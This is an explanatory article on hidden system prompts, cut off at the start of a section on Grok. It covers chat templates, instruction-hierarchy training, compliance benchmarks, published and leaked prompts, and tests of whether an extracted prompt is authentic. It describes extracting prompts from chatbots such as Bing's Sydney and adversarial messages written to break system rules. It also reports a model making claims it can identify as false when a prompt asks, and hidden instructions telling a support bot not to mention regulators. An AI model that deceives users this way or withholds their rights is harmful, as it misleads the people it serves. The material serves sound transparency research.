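# Hidden system prompts and what they do to the observed behavior of AI assistants

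## What is a system prompt, and how does it change what a model says?

A system prompt is text that a company or developer places before a conversation with an AI assistant. It contains instructions for the assistant and facts about its situation, such as the product it runs in. Assistants like ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text piece by piece. The model receives the system prompt together with the user's messages, but most users never see the system prompt. Neumann, Pi and Singh report in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct their models not to reveal them.

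This secrecy makes it hard for anyone studying an AI model to tell why it behaves as it does. An assistant that declines to share a political opinion may do so because of a line in its system prompt, its training, or both.

### From question to reply

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, gives an example in which the system message instructs the model to be a friendly chatbot that always answers like a pirate. The user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software stores these messages as two entries in a list, each with a role ("system" or "user") and a text.

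A language model takes its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a chat template converts the list of entries into that form. The template writes a marker that opens the system part, then the pirate instruction, then a marker that ends the message. It puts the user's question between another set of markers and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

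The model then calculates the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end marker. In the example, the model replied in pirate dialect that humans cannot eat helicopters, so the answer is none. Hugging Face warns that without the prompt's final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

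The system prompt is set apart from the rest of the sequence only by its position and the markers around it. These markers are conventions that differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model, but each needs its own markers and performs far worse with the wrong ones. OpenAI's ChatML format, which PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* reproduces, puts every system, user and assistant message between the same start and end tokens, with the role's name after the start token. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the developer supplies none, which complicates testing a model without one.

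### The reply as a draw from a distribution

Let $s$ stand for the system prompt, $c$ for the conversation so far, and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. The reply $y$, made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, is a random draw from

$$p(y \mid s, c; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid s, c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta).$$

The system prompt appears in every factor of the product, so it can affect the last word of a reply as much as the first. The weights, $\theta$, also appear in every factor, but the system prompt does not change them. If a company deletes a line from its prompt, the next conversation uses the same $\theta$ as the last one. Training changes $\theta$, and therefore changes the replies in every application that uses those weights.

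Companies can edit a system prompt at any time because doing so requires no retraining. Neumann and colleagues cite as an example the system prompts for Anthropic's Claude, which within months went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content of that kind.

The formula also shows why a single reply is weak evidence of a prompt's effect. Two replies to the same question can differ by chance alone, even when $s$, $c$ and $\theta$ are fixed. Measuring the effect requires comparing many replies under one prompt with many under another.

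### Why models follow system prompts

A base model is trained to continue text, and it treats the system prompt like any other part of the sequence it receives. Models learn to treat the system prompt as instructions for the whole conversation through later training on conversations in the chat format, and for some years this tendency was weak.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and strangers. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. To fix it, they proposed training models on examples that demonstrated a ranking of these sources. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put the pieces at different levels of the ranking, and trained the model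 to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, they trained the model to answer as if the user's instruction were not there, or to refuse if no other answer made sense.

One technique in that work uses a system prompt to produce training data. For tasks such as summarizing a text, Wallace and colleagues gave the model an extra system message telling it to treat any instructions inside the text as data. They collected the answers, threw out the failures, and trained the model on the rest without the extra message. This is called context distillation, which means training a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. The behavior ends up in the weights, so something a model does today with no system prompt may have begun as an instruction in one.

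OpenAI's current ranking has four levels: system messages, then messages from developers (firms that build their own applications on the model), then users, then the output of tools such as web search. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking precisely. Let $R_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $A_i$ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role from the top. If $R_{i-1}$ and $A_i$ have any replies in common, those replies form $R_i$. If they have none, the model ignores the conflicting instructions of role $i$, and $R_i$ is the same as $R_{i-1}$.

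Suppose the system message requires output in JSON, a data format. If a user asks for Spanish, the model follows both instructions and replies with JSON in Spanish. If the user asks for plain prose, the instructions conflict, and the model still replies in JSON.

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow this rule. In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies and training makes the well-graded ones more likely. A second model wrote user messages designed to make the model being trained break the higher-ranking instruction, tested them on GPT-5-Mini, and revised them. A short program then checked each reply. GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on a separate test of conflicts between system and user messages, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer messages. Training changed the model's weights but not the ranking, so the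 strength of a system prompt depends partly on training.

### How reliably they follow them

Models differ widely in how often they follow the system message when the user message conflicts with it. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. Given only one instruction, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system message contained one instruction and the user message the other, models followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

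A control experiment put both instructions in the user message to measure the effect of the system slot itself. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, moving an instruction into the system slot raised its success rate by 45 percentage points. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the rate by 29 points. In Gemma-3-27B, it made almost no difference, plausibly because that model's chat template has no separate system role and pastes the system text into the user's turn. The test covered format and style instructions in downloadable models, so the results may not carry over to weightier instructions or to the largest commercial systems.

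In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), McCauley, Kan and Martin of the security firm HiddenLayer ran 32 model configurations through 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with a system rule. On average, the models followed the system rule 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. Compliance also varied with the type of rule, as models kept to limits on topic and stance 93.8% of the time but obeyed a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time. On a matched set of scenarios, adding clauses such as an order to ignore override attempts raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%.

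With compatible requests, the average was 96.6%. That figure is probably the better guide to everyday use, since few users try to contradict instructions they cannot see. Most instructions in a hidden prompt don't conflict with what users ask, so they can be expected to work.

How closely a model follows its system prompt can also change between checkpoints, the fixed versions of a model's weights that a company releases over time. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than the company's recent models when a system prompt tells it to make claims it can identify as false. The same prompt may therefore have a different effect on a new checkpoint.

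### What comes before the user's first word

The term "system prompt" suggests one text by one author. In a finished product, several kinds of text can precede the user's first word:

- **The core prompt.** This is the company's general text. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, includes product facts, rules on refusals and medical questions, guidance on tone, and instructions for political topics. It also supplies news from after the model's training, such as the suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026.
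- **Tool descriptions.** A model can use a search engine or an email account only if its input describes the available functions. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, according to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, the system message lists the built-in tools along with the reasoning effort and the date at which the model's knowledge ends.
- **Blocks for particular features.** Switching on web search or memory can change the text. Anthropic uses different versions of its prompt for chats with web search on and for some chats with it off.
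- **Developer instructions.** A firm that builds a cooking app on someone else's model might add an order to suggest only healthy recipes.
- **User settings.** Many products let people store a preferred tone, a writing style or facts about themselves, and pass these on to the model as well.

Anthropic can also add text during a conversation. The Opus 5 prompt describes reminders that the company may send the model when an automatic filter fires or another condition is met. Anthropic appends the long-conversation reminder to the user's message, so the user's turn can contain words that the user did not write.

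*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which the model's maker, the company that deploys it and the user each add text, mostly without seeing what the others have added. The paper also shows that where text is placed can affect a model's output even when the content is the same. The researchers gave six commercial models the same demographic information about the user, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked them to describe various groups. The descriptions were more biased when the information was in the system prompt.

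Researchers can avoid some of these layers. Most people use an assistant through the company's website or app, which supplies a default system prompt. Developers and researchers can instead query the model through an API, a programming interface that normally leaves out the default prompt and lets them write their own. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company's apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation and that updates to it do not apply to the API. The two routes can give quite different results. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model responded appropriately in 69% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm through the API without a system prompt, and in 90% with the consumer apps' prompt, although the two setups also differed in how often the model reasoned before answering.

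### The attribution problem

Outsiders who see only a model's replies can have trouble telling whether a behavior comes from the system prompt or from training. Suppose a user pastes in a business plan and asks whether it is any good. Model A, with a one-line system prompt that calls it a helpful assistant, usually opens with praise. When a bank deploys Model A with an added instruction to begin with the most serious weakness, most replies open with criticism. Model B opens with criticism without that instruction because its maker trained it on the reports of strict examiners.

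| Weights | System prompt | Replies that open with criticism (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | "You are a helpful assistant." | 10 in 100 |
| Model A | The same, plus "Begin with the most serious weakness." | 90 in 100 |
| Model B | "You are a helpful assistant." | 90 in 100 |

A user who sees only replies cannot tell the bank's version of Model A from Model B. Asking the same question a thousand times would only make their estimate of the 90 figure more precise. The user can estimate the distribution of $y$ for a given $c$, but many pairs of $s$ and $\theta$ produce the same distribution. Users may then attribute to the model a character that comes from someone's choice of prompt, a misunderstanding that Neumann and colleagues warn about.

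Behavior is prompt-driven if it appears, disappears or changes when only the system prompt changes. The bank's harsh openings are prompt-driven, because Model A stops producing them when the added line is removed. A trained disposition is a tendency stored in the weights that appears across a stated range of prompts. Model B's harshness may be a trained disposition, but the table includes only one prompt for Model B, which isn't enough to establish this. A claim about a trained disposition has to state the range, because a tendency might persist across a hundred different job descriptions but disappear when the prompt directly orders the model to be kind.

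Even prompt-driven behavior depends on the weights. Model A turns critical on request because it was trained to follow system messages, and a model that follows them as unreliably as Llama-3.1-8B might drop the bank's rule as soon as a user asked for encouragement. A researcher can therefore test what changes when $s$ varies and $\theta$ stays fixed, or the reverse, but cannot divide a single reply into a share due to the prompt and a share due to the model. The API allows the first experiment because it lets the researcher write $s$. To apply the result to the public assistant, the researcher also needs the text of the company's own prompt.

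## Which default prompts do companies publish, and what do they leave out?

Anthropic publishes more of its consumer assistant's default prompts than any other large AI company, but the published text is only part of what its models receive.

### How Anthropic came to publish its prompts

In March 2024 Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly explained Claude 3's system prompt in detail. Five months later the company began publishing its prompts regularly, adding those of Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its online documentation. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) that each was dated 12 July 2024. VentureBeat reported that Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, promised to log later changes to the default prompts used on the website and in the mobile apps.

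Willison thought the prompts could serve as documentation that providers had never published elsewhere. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt included an instruction to respond as if completely face blind and never to name a person from a photograph. A user who saw Claude decline to identify a celebrity could now look up a possible reason. Willison wondered whether the same models might be better at identifying faces through the API, where the default prompt does not apply.

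By 2 September 2026, Anthropic had replaced its single page with an index and a page for each model, according to Willison's *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). The page for Claude Haiku 4.5 contained the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it posted that model's prompt the same day. The prompt was 31,881 characters long, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). The pages are available in several languages, but the prompts are in English.

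### What a published prompt contains

The prompt for Claude Opus 5 dated 9 November 2026 is a good example of the current form. It opens with facts about the company's products, including the names of the other Claude models and the apps where people can use them. It instructs the model to answer questions about prices or message limits by saying it doesn't know and pointing to the support site.

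In the Claude app's default prompt, Anthropic tells Opus 5 that the user may have selected one of the Fable models and that a safeguard may have redirected the question to Opus 5. Anthropic has said that, for Fable 5, this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Someone who tests Fable in the app on cybersecurity questions may therefore be reading replies from Opus 5.

Claude's default under the refusal rules is to help unless there is a concrete risk of serious harm. Stricter rules cover sexual content involving minors, weapons and malicious code. Claude must not write or explain malicious code, even for education, and it can tell users that claude.ai does not permit this even for legitimate purposes. That wording ties the rule to the website, so a refusal there is weak evidence of what the same model would do through the API.

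A short block covers medicines for children. If web search is on, the model should find the product's label and report the dose given there. If search is off, it should not give a dose from memory. Two parents who ask the same question could get different kinds of answer depending on whether search is on.

In the section on tone, Anthropic asks for warmth, brevity and plain language and bans particular words and phrases, apparently to correct the model's habits. The section on user wellbeing is among the longest. It includes an instruction that when Claude helps a suicidal person plan for safety, it should not name specific suicide methods, even to tell the person what to put out of reach. Such instructions can make up for weaknesses in a model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had regressed in conversations about suicide and self-harm and could improve in some areas of child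 safety. The company said it had largely dealt with these problems by updating the claude.ai prompt.

On politics, Anthropic wants the model to present the best case a position's defenders would make, and to end with opposing views. The model can decline to share its opinion on contested topics or to answer a complex question with a bare yes or no. It should answer questions about politicians and parties with the same willingness, effort and tone for every side. A refusal that matches one of these instructions may still come from training rather than the prompt.

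The prompt closes with the date at which the model's reliable knowledge ends, May 2026, and a placeholder that Anthropic's software replaces with the current date and time. Including these facts can distort tests of what a model knows about itself. Because of the placeholder, the published text differs slightly from what the model reads in any given conversation.

### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic became more explicit in autumn 2026 about what it leaves out. In October, it referred on its index page simply to the system prompt that its apps use at the start of every conversation. By late November, it had added that, for current models, it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The page gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many conversations use the public version.

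The published prompts also leave out tool descriptions. In April 2026, Willison asked Claude to list its tools with their exact descriptions, and it named 23, including web search, weather reports, maps, recipes and searches of past conversations (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). The published prompt for Opus 4.7 contained an instruction to call a tool named tool_search before claiming to lack a capability, but no description of that tool.

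Separate blocks for features such as memory contain further rules. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), Drew Breunig compared the prompts of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using an unofficial copy. The older prompt recommended one tool call for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research, while the newer one called for only as many as the model needed. The memory rules classify savings balances as sensitive financial details, but not monthly rent. None of this is in the core prompts that Anthropic publishes. If the copy is accurate, a researcher who relied on the official text would miss a change that could affect how often Claude searches the web.

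Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), dated 9 June, allowed the model to use a tool called end_conversation when a user mistreated it, after one warning. The prompt for its successor, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, does not mention the tool. Anthropic now asks the model to stay helpful to abusive users without becoming submissive.

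Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool anyway, and the model described two situations in which it would end a chat. If a user asked it to, it would first check that the user understood that this was permanent. If a user was persistently abusive, it would try several times to redirect the conversation, then give a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continued. When Willison asked where these rules came from, the model replied that they were in a block after the core prompt, along with rules on memory, web search and file creation.

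The evidence for that block is the model's own report. Language models can give plausible but false accounts of their input, and Fable 5.1 could also have learned the rules in training. Still, its answer differed from the older published prompt, which called for one warning and did not mention repeated attempts to redirect. The older prompt also named the tool without defining it, so if the tool worked, Anthropic must have supplied the definition somewhere else. An unpublished block on ending conversations therefore seems likely, though its exact wording is uncertain.

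Willison noted in September 2026 that Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its coding agent, or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Outsiders learn of changes to these prompts only indirectly. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that, according to an Anthropic employee, the company made the 80 percent cut because the Fable 5 generation of models works better with a smaller prompt.

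In November, 凤凰网 described a leaked file of 953,659 characters that someone had extracted from Claude Code running Fable 5.2. The article concluded that Anthropic had published less than 3.4% of the full prompt. However, it compared a coding agent's prompt with the published prompt for a chat app, so the figure doesn't measure what is missing from the chat app's published text. About a third of the file defined 128 tools. Despite the file's length, Anthropic could have cut the core instructions by 80% while the tools and other attachments grew, but nobody outside the company can check this without an official text.

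### What other companies publish

In May 2025, xAI began posting the prompts of its chatbot Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub, after it blamed an unauthorized edit for some of Grok's posts. Of the major AI companies The Verge checked for *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025), xAI and Anthropic were then two of the few with public prompts. xAI says the files cover the Grok assistant and the bot that answers users on the social network X. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the project, also lists templates for summarizing deep searches and for a feature called Grok Explain.

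xAI's published collection of prompts helps researchers only if it matches what the company runs. In July 2025 xAI was still updating the files by hand, and Willison found that a line xAI had just quoted from its own prompt was absent from the published history. The collection was still online in October 2025, but its contents may not have been current. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its consumer chat products, and did not mention xAI. Researchers using the files to interpret Grok's behavior should first compare the date of the latest change with the date of the test.

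Willison's statement implies that OpenAI, Google and Meta had not published the default prompts of ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI by April 2026. OpenAI did, however, publish the instructions for the command-line version of its coding agent, Codex, when it released that software as open source in 2025. Anthropic publishes the instructions for its chat assistant but not for its coding agent.

| Company | Product | Official prompt text | Date of the evidence |
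|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude apps | One version of the core prompt, with dated revisions | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Code, Claude Cowork | None | September 2026 |
| xAI | Grok | Files on GitHub, with a known gap in July 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | None | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Codex command-line tool | Included in the open-source code | 2025 |
| Google | Gemini app | None | April 2026 |
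| Meta | Meta AI | None | April 2026 |

When a company doesn't publish a product's prompt, researchers have to use unofficial copies. The online collection *System Prompts Leaks* includes prompts for GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Pro, among others.

### What version histories allow

Anthropic leaves old prompts online with their dates, so outsiders can compare them line by line. Willison built a public archive of them with Git, a program that tracks changes to files and can show which words changed between versions. A script checks Anthropic's documentation once a day, and the model GPT-5.6 Luna then summarizes any changes. Willison chose that model partly because he does not trust Claude to summarize its own prompts, since their contents might influence Claude's opinions.

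The archive lets readers compare the wording for different models. Fable 5.1's prompt forbids the model to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, with an exception for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Fable 5's published prompt has no such rule, and neither does the November version for Opus 5. Suppose a tester asks Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the app for the chorus of a recent hit, and only Fable 5.1 refuses. The difference in prompts could be enough to explain the result, but the tester might conclude that training had made Fable 5.1 more careful about copyright.

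Similar behavior in several models can also mislead, because it may come from text their prompts share. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a line to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts that is also in the Opus 4.5 prompt, as Willison (2025) pointed out. Under this instruction, Claude can insist on kindness from rude users and doesn't need to apologize to them. If all three models then behaved this way in the app, the shared line could be the reason.

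Dated revisions also show when Anthropic changed the instructions for a single model. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates the first Opus 5 prompt to 24 July. That version had general guidance on politics but nothing specific about candidates or voting. The 30 October version added the rules on politicians and parties, along with an instruction not to answer a voting question by pointing to the candidate or party associated with a user's personal characteristics. On 9 November Anthropic added instructions for helping people decide how to vote. The model may now name a candidate who fits the user's views, but it should not name a party or fill out a ballot.

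These revisions are close to natural experiments. If the weights of Opus 5 stayed the same, a researcher who had saved many of the app's answers to voting questions from early November could collect new answers after the 9th and compare the two sets. The comparison would not be conclusive, because Anthropic could have changed an unpublished block on the same day. The release of a new model is much less informative because the weights and the prompt usually change together, so either could explain differences between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the app.

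A version history doesn't show why a prompt changed. The lyrics rule appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, but the dates alone don't show whether he was right. Fable 5's prompt also had a paragraph telling Claude not to encourage users to rely on it or keep talking to it. Anthropic dropped that paragraph for Fable 5.1. Breunig suggested that the reason might be that it led to abrupt endings or, less charitably, that it reduced use of the product. Training might also have made the paragraph unnecessary, or Anthropic may have moved the rule to an unpublished block, as it seems to have done with the rules for ending conversations.

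## How far can a leaked or extracted prompt be trusted?

An extracted prompt is a copy of a hidden prompt that someone obtained from a model's output or a product's software. Some extracted prompts have proved accurate, but even a copy that is partly accurate can contain errors.

### Bing and the name Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chat version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. Within days Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, posted a list of instructions that the chatbot appeared to be following. The list named the chatbot Sydney, barred it from revealing that name, and set rules on tone, copyright and offensive jokes. Marvin von Hagen, a Munich student, separately obtained a closely matching list.

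The match was good evidence, because a language model that invents a document will usually invent a different one the next time. However, both lists came from the same chatbot, which could have repeated one false text. Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston then told The Verge that the rules were genuine, that the company was still changing them, and that Sydney was an internal code name for an earlier chat project. Her statement confirmed the list as a whole, but not every line of it.

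The text was genuine, but it left much of Bing's behavior unexplained. That same month, users published long conversations in which the chatbot declared its love for them or threatened them, and the list contained no instruction to do either.

### Collections and the Opus 5 copy

The same text may appear in *System Prompts Leaks* and several other public collections because people copy files between them, so finding it in many places is only weak evidence that it is genuine. An entry may also include the model's name but omit which features were switched on when someone copied the prompt.

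A copy of the Claude Opus 5 prompt posted in July 2026 is reportedly about 200,000 characters long. Anthropic's published prompt for the model, dated 24 July, has roughly 21,000. Anthropic leaves tool descriptions and feature blocks out of what it publishes, so the gap isn't a sign of forgery. But readers can check only about a tenth of the copy against the official text.

The copy and the official version contain the same block about safeguards that redirect questions from Fable 5 to Opus 5, but their passages on product documentation differ. In the official version, Anthropic tells the model that it has no access to documentation. The copy could be wrong here, or it could accurately record a chat with other features switched on, because the official version covers only some chats with web search off.

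The matching block would be stronger evidence if the copy had clearly appeared before the official text. Once a company has published a prompt, a forger can paste in the official passages and invent the rest. The two Opus 5 texts date from the same day, so such a forgery is hard to rule out, although a forger working from the official page would probably have copied the documentation passage too.

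### How a copy can mislead

When a model writes out its prompt, it can invent a plausible rule to fill a gap, or reproduce a line from its training data that the company has since deleted from the prompt. Omissions are harder to notice than inventions because nothing in the copy marks where text is missing.

An invented line in a leaked or extracted prompt can make a trained tendency look like a result of the prompt, while a missing line can make behavior caused by the prompt look like a result of training.

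An outdated copy misleads in the same way as an incomplete one. Anthropic's July prompt for Opus 5 has no section on children's medicines and no advice against stock phrases such as "worth noting", while the 30 October version has both. A researcher who used the July copy to interpret November replies might attribute the model's caution about doses to training rather than to the newer prompt. Small details can help date a copy. For example, the section on tone uses the spelling "judgement" in the July version and "judgment" in the October version.

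Two accurate copies can differ because the prompt varies with the date and the features switched on. An extracted copy may combine the core prompt, feature blocks and user settings without showing who wrote what. If a user has used the settings to request blunt answers, that request could appear among the company's own rules, and readers might mistake it for company policy.

### Checking the text

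Comparing copies from different people, accounts and days can reveal some of these problems. Lines that appear in every copy probably belong to the core prompt, while lines that appear only when search is on probably belong to the search block. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence if they share an origin or the model could have learned the text in training.

Researchers can check an extracted prompt more directly when the developer has published an official version. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that an extracted copy of the Grok 4.1 Fast prompt had a semantic similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. Such scores measure how close two texts are in overall meaning, so a long copy with one invented prohibition could still score well. Researchers who want to explain a particular behavior need to compare the relevant lines word for word.

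Sometimes the prompt text is found in software that the company distributes, such as an app or the code of a web page. This is strong evidence that the company wrote the text, because it did not pass through a model that could have invented or dropped parts of it. It is weaker evidence that a model receives the text, because software can contain unused drafts and instructions meant for a different product.

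Companies can confirm both points, but their statements are often general. "These rules are genuine" could mean that every line is current, or only that the company once used something similar.

### Testing a copy by behavior

A copied rule can also be tested against the assistant's behavior. The best rules to test are those a model would be unlikely to follow without being told to, such as Opus 5's November rule that it may name a fitting candidate but not a party. If a copy contained that odd distinction and the assistant followed it, that would be much stronger evidence for the copy than a refusal to help build a bomb.

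Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). They designed it for prompt owners who suspect that someone else is using their text. A researcher can use the same test to ask whether a public assistant runs on a leaked prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, set out the steps, which in this case would be:

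1. Write $n$ questions and ask the public assistant each of them $k$ times.
2. Ask a reference copy of the model the same questions, $k$ times each, with the leaked text as its system prompt.
3. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. Average the embeddings from each source to get $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and calculate their cosine similarity:

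$$s_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert \mu_1 \rVert \, \lVert \mu_2 \rVert}$$

5. For each question, mix the $2k$ answers from both sources and divide them at random into two groups of $k$. Recalculate the similarity, and repeat the shuffle many times.
6. Count the share of shuffles in which the similarity is as low as $s_{\text{obs}}$ or lower. This share is the p-value. If it falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05, conclude that the prompts differ.

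If both sources have the same prompt and are otherwise identical, the source of an answer makes no difference, and the real division of answers by source should look like one of the random ones. Shuffling within each question keeps differences between topics from affecting the result. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, the p-value is 0.004, and the researcher rejects the idea that the prompts are the same.

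If 300 of 1,000 random shuffles of the answers produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.3 and the test returns "insufficient evidence". That result doesn't show that the copy is authentic, because the researcher may have collected too few answers, or asked about history when the two prompts differ only on medicine.

The test can also reject a nearly perfect copy. Kröger and Barkett note that Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce detectable differences. A rejection therefore doesn't show whether the leaked text is fabricated or just has a few wrong words.

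Kröger and Barkett used the method to look for ideological changes to a prompt. In trials with short prompts on three models, it flagged 407 of 417 comparisons in which the prompts differed and 5 of 183 in which they were identical. They also compared xAI's published Grok 4 prompt with a version they edited to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The test detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged comparisons. In all these trials, they knew both prompts and held the model fixed. A researcher testing a public assistant has only the suspected prompt and may not be able to match the product's weights, tools and settings.

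Those other layers can strongly affect a model's output. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, or adding an instruction through the chat template altered between 33% and 78% of outputs. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a scan of 75 access points on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers. The scan found that 44% of the access points departed from the model's official chat template and that some added hidden system prompts. A researcher who runs the reference model through such a service may reject a genuine copy of a prompt because the service added text that should not have been in the comparison.

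### Later tests

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, developed a test that tolerates small differences. They check whether a suspect's answers are closer to those produced by the original prompt than answers from an unrelated prompt are. For question $k$, the score is

$$\delta_k = \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{\text{suspect}}) - \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{\text{unrelated}}),$$

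where each $\mu_k$ is the average embedding of several answers to that question. If the score is positive for more than half of the questions, the test declares a match.

Across 288,000 responses from four models, Chen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.876 when the original and the suspect ran on the same model, and 0.725 when the models differed. AUC is the chance that a true match scores higher than a non-match, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The choice of questions also mattered. The prompt had a large effect on answers to math word problems but almost none on a general-knowledge test, where most questions have one accepted answer.

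The same tolerance means that a match can't confirm a prompt's exact wording. On Claude, AUC stayed at 0.889 or above even after another model had completely rewritten the prompt, and simulated extractions with errors were at least as easy to match as careful paraphrases. The unrelated prompts set a different task in the same field, such as checking drug interactions instead of making a diagnosis. The test can therefore distinguish a diagnostic assistant's prompt from one for drug interactions, but these results don't show that it could distinguish July's version of a prompt from October's.

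*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* contains a starker example, in which paraphrasing the system prompt left every output decision unchanged. Two prompts with different wording can therefore have the same effect on everything a researcher measures. An accurate paraphrase is enough for some purposes, since it still identifies what the company asked for, but it can't settle a dispute over one exact sentence.

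False mismatches also remain a problem. When Chen and colleagues added one sentence asking for a formal academic tone, AUC on a task with short answers fell from 0.978 to 0.547. An unpublished style block in a consumer product could plausibly hide a real match in the same way.

Researchers can also look for changes without a copy of the prompt. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a model to judge whether two ordinary conversations came from the same combination of model and system prompt. On prompts it had not seen in training, its AUC was 0.77 with one conversation per agent and 0.94 with 50. Someone who saved conversations on the day a copy appeared could later compare them with new ones to check whether the assistant had changed, which would suggest that the copy might be out of date. The result wouldn't show which had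 changed, the prompt or the model.

### The hidden instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

A case from October 2026 shows how the checks can give different results for the same text. Dan Saltman of Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found instructions for an AI hidden from view in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. In *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (2026), he counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of the 545 pages he checked. Most were harmless, such as explanations of terms that people confuse.

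One block covered users who could not delete their accounts because they had lost their phone or number. It gave the waiting periods for automatic deletion, followed by the instruction "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Another block, for users who mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action, instructed the AI not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly". The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they have a right to complain to a regulator.

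The evidence that these words were on WhatsApp's pages is very strong. They came from the company's site, not from a chatbot's description of itself. The Internet Archive saved a copy of the account-deletion page with the text on 9 October and another without it on 18 October. WIRED's journalists checked the archived code themselves, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026). Redact may benefit from stories about privacy, but readers can check the wording without relying on its account.

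WhatsApp told WIRED that the instructions were for the support chatbot that people reach by messaging WhatsApp Support, and that a bug, since fixed, had made them appear in the pages. The case therefore does not concern Meta AI, the company's general assistant. WhatsApp said it wanted its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". The reply leaves open whether the chatbot received the text in its system prompt or along with help articles that it looked up.

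Nobody has shown that the chatbot followed the instructions. The Hacker News notes that Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers. The text has been removed from the pages, but the chatbot may still have it, so a researcher could still pose as a locked-out user in Europe and ask the chatbot where to complain. If it named the Irish Data Protection Commission, the instruction would not be working in that conversation. If it didn't mention regulators, either the instruction or a habit from training could be the reason.

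## When a company blames a prompt edit, can outsiders check?

Three times in 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI blamed a change in instructions for offensive or slanted output from its chatbot Grok. Outsiders could confirm most of the February explanation, less of the May one and very little of the July one.

Grok's own app and the Grok account that replies to users on X can run on different prompts, so the prompt for one may not explain the other's behavior.

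### February: a line that users could read

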